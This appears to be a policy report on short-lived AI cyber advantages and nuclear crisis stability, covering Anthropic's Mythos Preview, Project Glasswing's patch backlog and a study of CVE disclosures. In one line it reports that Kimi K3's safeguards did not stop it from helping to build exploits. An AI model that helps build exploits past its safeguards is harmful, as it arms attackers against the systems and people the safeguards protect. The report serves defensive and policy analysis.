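# Early Access for Defenders, Shared Defences and Nuclear Restraint as Answers to Short-Lived AI Advantages

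## Short-lived AI advantages and the temptation to strike first

A transient window is a period, usually of months, in which one side has an AI capability that its rivals lack and cannot yet defend against. The most important such capability here is finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that did this better than any earlier automated system. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and software maintainers through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, instead of selling it openly. Competitors began to catch up within weeks. Between states with nuclear weapons, such a lead revives a problem that strategists worked on in the 1950s, when they considered how a government that holds or faces a temporary advantage may come to think that attacking now is safer than waiting.

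### From a flaw to an attack

Large programs contain mistakes. Most are harmless, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do what the program's makers meant to forbid, such as reading other people's files or running commands on a machine. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, meaning code or input that reliably triggers the mistake and takes advantage of it. After that, the attacker usually has to work from the first machine towards the machines that matter. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an April 2026 interview, that Mythos had found and exploited flaws, one of them 27 years old, in code that had survived decades of use and millions of automated tests.

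A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the product's maker has a fix. Even after the fix appears, each affected machine stays exposed until somebody installs it, and the people who run hospitals or power grids cannot always switch systems off to do so. The patch gap is the time between the discovery or publication of a flaw and the installation of the fix on the systems at risk. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told ChinaTalk that "it's pretty open season" when only the attacker knows of the flaw. He described the process as a race between those who exploit a problem and those who must identify it, fix it and spread the fix.

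A model that finds software flaws is dual-use, because the same list of flaws can be used to repair the code or to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release. It also reports that defenders are now held up by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. This delay favours attackers in the short run, because they need only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to patch them all.

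Finding software flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. A defender can often repair a flaw without building a working exploit. A rival that trails in exploitation may therefore be able to fix its own code well before it can attack anyone else's, which would make it less exposed while the leader's advantage lasts.

### How long a lead lasts

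The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading AI models since 2023. Its mid-2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI chose two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, as the likely open-weight leaders and put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

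The spread comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each measuring a particular skill such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not a frontier model even then, so its lag on long attacks is greater than the headline figure. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also have no active defenders,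 so they provide little evidence about attacks on a well-guarded network.

A bigger caution is that the frontier models behind the 4 to 7 month estimate date from November 2025 to February 2026, before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Tests from July suggest that the hardest capabilities take longer to copy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that K3 nonetheless beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to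 build exploits.

Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security firm Semgrep, made the same distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them when he spoke to SC Media in July. His firm had found GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Claude models at detecting one common class of access-control flaw, in one run on one dataset. But he considered Mythos's real achievement to be turning flaws into working exploits at scale, and said of that ability, "Nothing open-weight is close to that." Semgrep has access to Mythos through Glasswing, so he had used both.

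Anthropic's lead over other American developers was far shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Only Mythos Preview finished a second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The two were almost level on the six longest of AISI's short-form tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more. SC Media reported that by July OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building. This suggests that Mythos did not depend on a secret that only Anthropic had, but it did not give a hostile government the same tool, because OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber functions to approved users.

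On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* acknowledged that a developer's warnings about its own product invite suspicion of marketing. But Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor also told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up in "something like six months".

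A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that frontier models complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a follower 4 to 7 months behind would manage tasks about a third to a little over half as long as the leader's. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and AISI could not say whether they marked the start of a faster one.

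The window between two states can be shorter or longer than the lag between their AI models. It can close early if the lagging state repairs the flaws that the leader's model would find, even if it uses a weaker model to do so. It can also stay open after the lagging state has an equal model, for as long as the patch gap leaves old flaws unrepaired. Public releases are also weak evidence of which models a government's own agencies have.

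### What makes a crisis stable

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. A crisis is unstable when a state has a strong first-strike incentive, meaning it expects to do much better by attacking now than by waiting and perhaps being attacked. In nuclear strategy, the main protection is a second-strike capability, meaning forces and communications that would survive an attack well enough to retaliate. Missiles in hardened silos and on submarines at sea serve this purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called "a force that can survive" perhaps the most important requirement.

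Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive an attack and on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems by which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. NC3 runs on computers and networks, so an AI lead in software exploitation matters for nuclear strategy. An intruder who could blind the warning system or cut the link to the launch crews would threaten a country's ability to retaliate without touching a warhead. Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that very advanced AI might make possible "a splendid first cyber strike", which he raised as a contingency to plan for. No public test has shown anything close to this. AISI's ranges imitate small, undefended company networks, and success there is poor evidence about a nuclear command system. In a crisis, however,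 governments act on what they fear the other side can do.

### The leader's motive and the laggard's fear

A short-lived AI advantage gives the side that is ahead a reason to act quickly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, that the first-mover advantage in AI-driven cyber operations is "significant but perishable". If the leading side waits six months, its rival may have patched the flaws it could have exploited or have an equal model.

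A state that hurries to use a short-lived advantage need not attack. Danzig suggested that it could secure its own systems before others can attack them, and plant exploits in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. Buchanan thought that a state with Mythos would mostly want a quiet, lasting presence in foreign networks, for intelligence or for later use. The war in Ukraine gives his view some support. Russia opened it with a cyber attack on the satellite company Viasat, but Sulmeyer observed that nobody then built on the success, and cyber operations have mattered little on the battlefield since. The leader is therefore most likely to break in and stay hidden. This still carries risk, because a government that discovers an intruder in its military networks during a crisis cannot easily tell espionage from preparation for sabotage.

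The laggard may attack even if it has no wish to, because it expects the leader to attack. Schelling (1958) gave the classic account of this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

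Schelling wanted to know whether small fears of this kind must feed on each other until someone fires. His first model gave a surprising answer. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a war in which both attack at once 0, a successful surprise attack h, and falling victim to one −h, with h less than 1, so that both prefer peace. Let P be the chance that the other side attacks when it has no good reason to, through error or madness. A side then does better to hold back as long as

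P < 1 − h

While each side's fear of attack stays under its limit, the fears do not compound, and each side can see that the other has no reason to strike. If one side's fear goes even slightly over its limit, that side prefers to attack, the other can work this out, and both attack. The limit shrinks as h grows, so when a surprise attack is worth nearly as much as peace, a very small suspicion is enough to make both sides attack.

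When an AI advantage is short-lived, calming one side is not enough, because the other side's fear can end the peace for both. The reassuring half of the result also depends on Schelling's explicit assumption that both sides know both probabilities and know that the other knows them. But states in an AI race do not know how good the other's best model is or what it has already broken into.

Schelling himself found the model too tidy, because it produced either no war or certain war and never the gradual spiral he had described. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2019) presents Schelling's second model in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*. In this model, each side adjusts the sensitivity of a warning system. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms, which can set off a mistaken war. Each side keeps adjusting to the other's current risk of attacking by mistake. If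 the two reactions multiplied together come to less than one, each round of alarm is smaller than the last and the spiral dies out, but otherwise it sustains itself.

Wilson argues that Schelling took this notion of stability from the Keynesian economic models of his youth, and that other strategists only later attached it to the well-protected retaliatory force. The distinction still matters because a state with submarines that nobody can find can still be dangerously jumpy if it suspects that somebody has tampered with its warning systems.

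### What a decision to strike turns on

Both accounts depend on three factors: the chance of disabling the other side's retaliation, the damage if retaliation comes anyway, and the fear that the other side will strike first. An AI lead may raise the leader's estimate of its chance of disabling retaliation, and it raises the laggard's fear of being struck first. It does little to change the damage from retaliation, which remains enormous between nuclear powers and is the main reason to think that most periods of AI advantage will pass without an attack.

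Rivals have reason to work on these quantities together. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first printed in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, even if they do not trust each other. His paper on surprise attack made the same point with two wary business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. He also warned that such schemes can quickly become outdated, since a satellite that provides warning one year may guide an attacker's missiles the next. An AI capability that changes every few months will make them outdated even sooner.

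Three kinds of measure now aim to reduce the temptation to strike first. Defender-first access gives an AI model to people who protect systems before that model, or an equally capable one, is generally available, so that they can fix flaws before attackers reach them. Shared defence gives protective tools or findings to the rival itself, applying Schelling's padlock idea to software. A restraint pledge is a declared promise not to use a capability against a particular kind of target, in this case the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

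## Project Glasswing: a vulnerability-finding model for defenders first

In 2025, before any company badly needed a design for defender-first access, a group of researchers had already proposed one. They urged AI developers to practise differential access, the wider policy of shaping who may use a cyber-capable AI model so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers at the time mostly asked how criminals might misuse a new capability, and seldom asked which defenders could make good use of it. But withholding a capability from everybody is risky too. A hostile intelligence service can steal the model, build its own or use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, and its targets would have had no chance to prepare. The researchers called this an "offensive overhang".

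### Matching the model to the defender

They described three approaches, which grow stricter as the model becomes more dangerous. "Promote access" is for weaker models, which the developer releases openly while helping important defenders to adopt them, with funding if needed. Under "manage access", the developer verifies its customers and unlocks more capabilities for those it trusts. A maker of operating systems might get the model with almost no safeguards. A small security firm could use it to build a demonstration exploit but not to plan a campaign against a named target, and the public would get a version that refuses both. They reserved "deny by default" for models that could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state agency. Even then, they wanted developers to give a few defenders access, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring.

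To judge the danger, a developer would rate the model on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) and use its highest score in any area. So a model that is mediocre at most security work but superb at writing exploits would count as dangerous.

To choose defenders, the developer first sets a goal, preferably a narrow one. Thousands of candidates could help reduce flaws in open-source software, but if the goal is to reduce them before release, the developer can go straight to the people who write the code. It then rates each candidate on criticality, meaning how much harm would follow if attackers got in, and on maturity, meaning how secure the organisation already is and how well it could adopt a new tool. Large software and cloud companies such as Apple and Microsoft score high on both and come first. Operators of power grids and water systems are also a priority,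 but many lack the staff to use such a model, so the developer may do more good by equipping the security firms that protect them. Independent researchers and universities come next. They are skilled, but there are too many to supervise closely, and they would be the first to lose access if models suddenly became more dangerous. Ties to a hostile country count against any candidate.

The researchers sketched four schemes to show how the parts might fit together. Companies that make security products for the energy sector could get early and extra access, while governments provide test sites. Vetted security researchers could ask a model for working exploits that it would refuse to give anyone else. Before releasing a model, a developer could have a small group of major software makers use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. The owner of an extremely dangerous model could keep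 it in-house, stage attacks on its clients' systems as a skilled state would, and tell them what it found.

Early access might add little for the largest companies, which have the money and the motive to buy such tools anyway. Attackers might also respond by hacking the chosen defenders.

### What Anthropic set up

Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, draws on several of these ideas. It centres on a small group of major software makers, and its admission rule was deny by default. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve partners: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before it released any model of that class to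 the public.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source bodies: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Most of the promised support was credits, which can only partly relieve the shortage that soon appeared of people to check and repair code.

Anthropic also runs the model itself. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reports its findings to the maintainers, who look after each project's code, often as volunteers. Maintainers can benefit without using the model, much as clients would under the scheme for extremely dangerous models.

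On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the main test for entry is how critical an organisation's services are. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. The programme has some 200 members, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools.

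In October Anthropic moved towards managed access. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, it folded Glasswing into a larger three-tier programme and placed existing members in the least restricted tier, whose members it vets with the US government.

None of the twelve named partners is Chinese, and the launch announcement calls such capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Some of the protection still extends to other countries, including China. When a maintainer repairs the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, a server in Shanghai can install the same update as one in Ohio. Repairs to a partner's private systems, such as a bank's payment software, protect only that partner and its customers.

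### From discovery to installed fix

*Project Glasswing: An initial update*, Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, gives the example of a flaw in WolfSSL, an open-source library that handles encryption on billions of devices. When such a device connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a signed file that proves the site belongs to the bank. Mythos Preview found a mistake in that check and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and make a fake banking site look genuine.

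Finding flaws has become easier than validating them. The model reads the code, records a candidate flaw and estimates its severity. The candidate then waits for validation. Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to reproduce the flaws, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. By 22 May reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. A maintainer who trusted the model's own ratings would therefore have treated many lesser flaws, and some that did not exist, as urgent.

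Anthropic then discloses each finding privately. By industry convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner, which gives users time to update. Until then Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can later use it to check that the published details match the original.

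The maintainers then have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, as wolfSSL's maintainers have done. Anthropic said this takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw, but six weeks into the programme that average could include only flaws already fixed. The patch gap closes only once every manufacturer that built wolfSSL into a product has issued its own update and owners have installed it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to learn what was wrong, and a model that writes exploits well makes this quicker.

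Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings on a public dashboard, which gives a sense of where they accumulate. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's wording of 22 May, and the progress report of the same day gives two more figures. All these counts are Anthropic's own.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
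| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates. About 28,000 others had been neither reviewed nor sent straight to maintainers. Another 4,458 flaws had reached maintainers but had no known fix. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace, and it has partly avoided that step by sending reports directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. The maintainers then have to check those reports themselves. The dashboard doesn't show how many patches have been installed, and Anthropic notes there that a released patch may not be widely installed.

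### Vendors, volunteers and utilities

A well-staffed vendor can handle nearly every stage of finding and fixing a flaw itself. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. These examples come from Anthropic, which had reason to pick good ones, but Mozilla's fixes are in a public product.

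The vendor's advantage does not depend on having the strongest model. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's own code with a weaker public model. Businesses using it patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, a much faster rate than open-source maintainers managed with reports from Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is because the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

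Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. Curl has had years of close scrutiny, so a neglected project might get more from the same scan. But wrong reports also take up volunteers' time, because volunteers have to work out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, whether someone has already reported it, and whether it falls within what the project undertakes to protect.

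Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. It has since launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Patrick Garrity, a researcher who has followed the programme for the security firm VulnCheck, objects in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that this shifts the work of validating findings onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help. The objection is stronger for a volunteer with a few spare hours a week than for a project with paid staff, which may prefer raw results now to polished reports in six months.

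An electricity or water company is worse placed than either. Its control equipment usually comes from other manufacturers, so it cannot write the fix. Engineers designed much of that equipment decades ago to run safely and without interruption, and a restart can mean cutting off supply. The company therefore has to test an update, document the change for its regulator and wait for planned maintenance. Firefox users may have a fix within days, while a utility may need months or longer for an equally simple one. A better model does not bring the maintenance date forward, though it may help the utility identify which machines to isolate in the meantime.

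Many attacks on utilities need no software flaw. The attackers who caused the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, in 2021 got in through a remote-access account that did not require a second login check. Anthropic therefore advises network defenders to use such checks, strict default settings and thorough logs, which help whether or not a patch arrives in time.

These differences matter for crisis stability because an attacker in a war would care more about power grids than about browsers. Military command systems are probably more like the utility's systems than Mozilla's, since they too are often old, isolated and hard to take out of service. Defender-first access is therefore likely to work fastest on software, such as browsers, that matters least to a first strike.

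### Counting the flaws

Anthropic's reported totals have grown quickly. In its 22 May progress report, it said Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first weeks. On 6 October it reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own open-source scanning up to October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as saying that more than 33,000 of these had so far been rated critical or high.

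Both totals count flaws found rather than fixed, but the May figure covers only serious flaws while the October figure covers all severities, so the fair comparison is between 10,000 and 33,000 serious flaws. The October figure also comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that assumes the partners who did not reply found flaws at a similar rate. Those who replied may be the ones with the most to report.

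Outsiders have had little evidence to check the partners' numbers against. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" and was puzzled that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since they would help attackers, but this does not explain why it could not publish how many flaws each partner had fixed. Techzine reported that Anthropic has since allowed partners to share their findings more widely, including with regulators. This may eventually produce better evidence.

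The open-source figures are easier to examine, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes with a status for each finding. In November, Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among its 7,349 entries, more than a quarter of the total. VulnCheck questions how this fits with Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are valid. Part of the answer is that Anthropic's dashboard counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely ever to fix it. The percentage is therefore good evidence that the models seldom invent bugs, but it doesn't measure how many new and useful reports maintainers receive.

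Garrity also found only 217 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches. His count relies on Anthropic's records, so it can show whether they are consistent but not whether a given flaw is real. By either count, most of the reported flaws have no known fix.

### How long the backlog would take to clear

The figures of 22 May allow a rough estimate. From the launch on 7 April to that date is 45 days, or about 6.4 weeks. If maintainers fixed 97 flaws in that time, they fixed about 15 a week, and the other 1,499 would take

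1,499 ÷ 15.1 ≈ 99 weeks

or nearly two years. AISI had put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, and Anthropic expected other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. On this estimate, most of the reported flaws would still be open when attackers got a model that could find them.

The estimate has several weaknesses, which do not all bias it in the same direction. Anthropic had started scanning before the launch, so the true weekly rate was probably lower than 15. But most reports were recent and still inside the 90-day window, so Anthropic expected many more patches soon. It also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Some reports need no fix, especially among those that nobody outside Anthropic had checked. The calculation also counts trivial and critical flaws equally. Maintainers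 had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by 22 May, and at that rate the other 455 would take about 39 weeks. That is within Anthropic's forecast for its rivals, but it leaves out 827 more confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic had yet to report.

By November, maintainers had fixed 532 more flaws in the 23.4 weeks since 22 May, or about 23 a week, so the pace had risen by half. But Anthropic reported about 149 new flaws a week over the same period. The number of flaws without a known fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, and at 23 fixes a week it would take about 196 weeks to clear them even if no further reports came in. Garrity's counts from the ledger show even slower progress, with only 15 more fixes between September and November.

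Many reports still had no known fix long after the 90 days had run out, despite the hope that patches would follow. Even if all 629 fixes known by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports, about three in five, would have had no known fix more than five months later. The number is higher if any of the fixes were for newer reports, though some of the reports without a known fix may have been mistaken or patched silently.

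Early access can help defenders even while the queue grows. Once maintainers repair a flaw, a rival that later gets an equal model cannot use it against updated machines, and maintainers can repair the most serious flaws first. The figures also cover only open-source software, where fixes depend most on volunteers. But Glasswing has not eliminated all exploitable flaws within the few months that the lead was likely to last.

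The backlog also affects rival states. Anthropic, its reviewers and the maintainers now know of thousands of unfixed flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic has discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. A hostile spy agency that stole the full list would have a ready supply of targets. The 2025 researchers foresaw this danger when they warned that attackers might go after the chosen defenders. A government outside the programme can see the hashes and the totals but cannot tell which of its own systems the flaws affect, or who else has seen the details.

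## What early access did to disclosures and attacks

Glasswing's largest members repair their own code with paid staff, so the open-source backlog is a poor guide to how they fared. Their record is also easier to check. When a company publishes a flaw in its product, the flaw normally receives a CVE number and an entry in an international catalogue, which gives the product, the date, the severity and often the finder's name. Other catalogues list the flaws that attackers have used. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London combined these records to work out what early access to Mythos Preview had changed. The paper covers all 176,384 CVEs from January 2024 to October 2026.

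### Separating access from everything else

Comparing the number of flaws a firm disclosed before and after the launch would be misleading, because disclosures were rising across the industry. Monthly CVEs rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

Mosk therefore used a method called difference in differences. He measured how much disclosures changed at the firms with access, then subtracted the change over the same months at firms without it. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as better public AI tools, and of lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a small router maker. The result is the effect of access, as long as disclosures in the two groups would otherwise have grown at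 the same percentage rate.

The firms with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many small makers of network equipment. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. Russian firms are also barred, but adding them made no difference because they accounted for only ten flaws. The comparison ran from October 2025 to September 2026, covering six months on either side of the launch.

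Mosk's second comparison group was 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. He ended this comparison in May because some of them may have received Mythos when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, and Anthropic did not name the new members. Later months could have skewed the comparison, since Oracle went from publishing about 28 flaws a month before the launch to about 719 a month from June to September.

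In simplified form, he estimated

log(1 + N) = firm level + month level + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws a firm published in a month. The firm level is what is usual for that firm, and the month level is what affected all firms that month. Access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise. Logarithms turn equal percentage rises into equal steps, so one equation can cover both large and small firms. Adding 1 to N keeps the months in which a firm published nothing.

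With the Chinese firms as the comparison group, β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, firms with access published roughly 120 per cent more flaws than they otherwise would have, or about 36 extra per firm each month, on a previous average of 29. When Mosk tested a false launch date a year earlier, the effect vanished, as it should. Leaving out any single partner, even Google, changed the result only moderately.

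Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose to about two and a half times their expected level. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply clearing out old reports, which would have waited longer.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos

The doubling depends heavily on the comparison with China. Against the 26 large firms elsewhere, β was 0.339, or about 40 per cent more disclosures, and the estimate was less certain. Timing explains part of the difference, because that comparison covers only two months after the launch, April and May, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller. But unlike Huawei, Oracle and Adobe could buy the same public American models as Microsoft, so the comparison with them comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos.

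To check for this problem, Mosk allowed for a separate jump from February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a strong public model that the Chinese firms also could not use. The effect from April then fell to 0.486, or about 63 per cent. This adjustment probably removes too much, because the partners were already using Mythos in March. A range of 63 to 120 per cent is a fairer reading of the Chinese comparison than a doubling.

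The credits in the CVE records are a further reason for doubt. The average partner's own security team published about 4 flaws a month before access and 32 afterwards, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model helped. But outsiders' reports of flaws in the same firms' products rose from about 18 to 54 a month, a larger absolute increase. Some of these outsiders may work for other partners, but most independent researchers had only public models. Their success suggests that much of the rise came from AI tools in general, or from the attention Glasswing drew to these products.

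Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tracked disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 large organisations. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts these disclosures at 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives about 1,500 such flaws for June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. These figures have no comparison group, so they show the size of the rise but not its cause, and money may also have contributed.

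Epoch AI warned that partners using Anthropic's credits would have searched far more code than before, and that an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Epoch thought Mythos's clearer advantages were in building exploits, where it estimated the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, and in raising fewer false alarms. If that is right, a government could get part of the security benefit by paying to scan code widely with models that are already public.

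Anthropic also chose its partners for the importance of their software, and these partners have some of the best security teams in the world. Mosk's method removes the fixed advantage this gives them, but it doesn't remove any acceleration that would have happened anyway. The results don't carry over to a water company or a hospital.

Changes in Chinese disclosure rules could also bias the comparison. Since 2021, the rules have required vendors to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and have restricted what anyone may share abroad. Constant rules would not affect the result, but a tightening after April would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made Glasswing look more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 per month after the launch, and the share that came through independent bodies, which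 need no permission from the vendor, barely moved. He acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

### Fixing speed and outside researchers

Twice as many flaws might have overwhelmed the people who write fixes. Mosk looked for delays at vendors using the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports of flaws to software makers. It records when it reported each flaw and publishes the details once the vendor has released a fix. Across 658 flaws, Mosk found no slowdown at the Glasswing firms relative to other vendors, and could rule out one of more than about 13 per cent. He also found that Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, passed on fixes for the partners' flaws within a median of one day, even though they had no access to Mythos.

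Both checks cover only flaws that vendors had already fixed and published, so they miss any still in a company's private queue. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms, while Anthropic claimed that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks. Even allowing for exaggeration by Anthropic and for partners outside Mosk's sample, most of what the partners found had not yet been published. Fixing flaws may still be the bottleneck for these companies, as it is for open-source volunteers, with the backlog hidden from the public.

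Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Many earn money from bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports, and they now had to compete with in-house teams using Mythos. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws per person there than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many per person as the second group in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop work altogether.

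The 57 per cent decline amounts to only about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' products. Part of it may continue a drift that began in 2025. The decline is consistent with the threefold rise in outside reports to the same firms, because most of that rise came from newcomers with no credits in 2024. The researchers' move towards other code could still spread some of Glasswing's benefit to firms that never had the model.

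### A smaller share of flaws, the same number of attacks

Publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it but also shows attackers where to look. To see which effect was stronger, Mosk used records of real attacks from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and VulnCheck. He counted a flaw as a zero-day if attackers were using it by the day it became public.

| Share of the partners' flaws that attackers used | Before launch | Change against Chinese firms | Before launch | Change against large non-Chinese firms |
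|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | 1.4% | −0.9 points | 1.6% | −0.6 points* |
| Within three months | 1.7% | −0.8 points* | 1.9% | −1.2 points |
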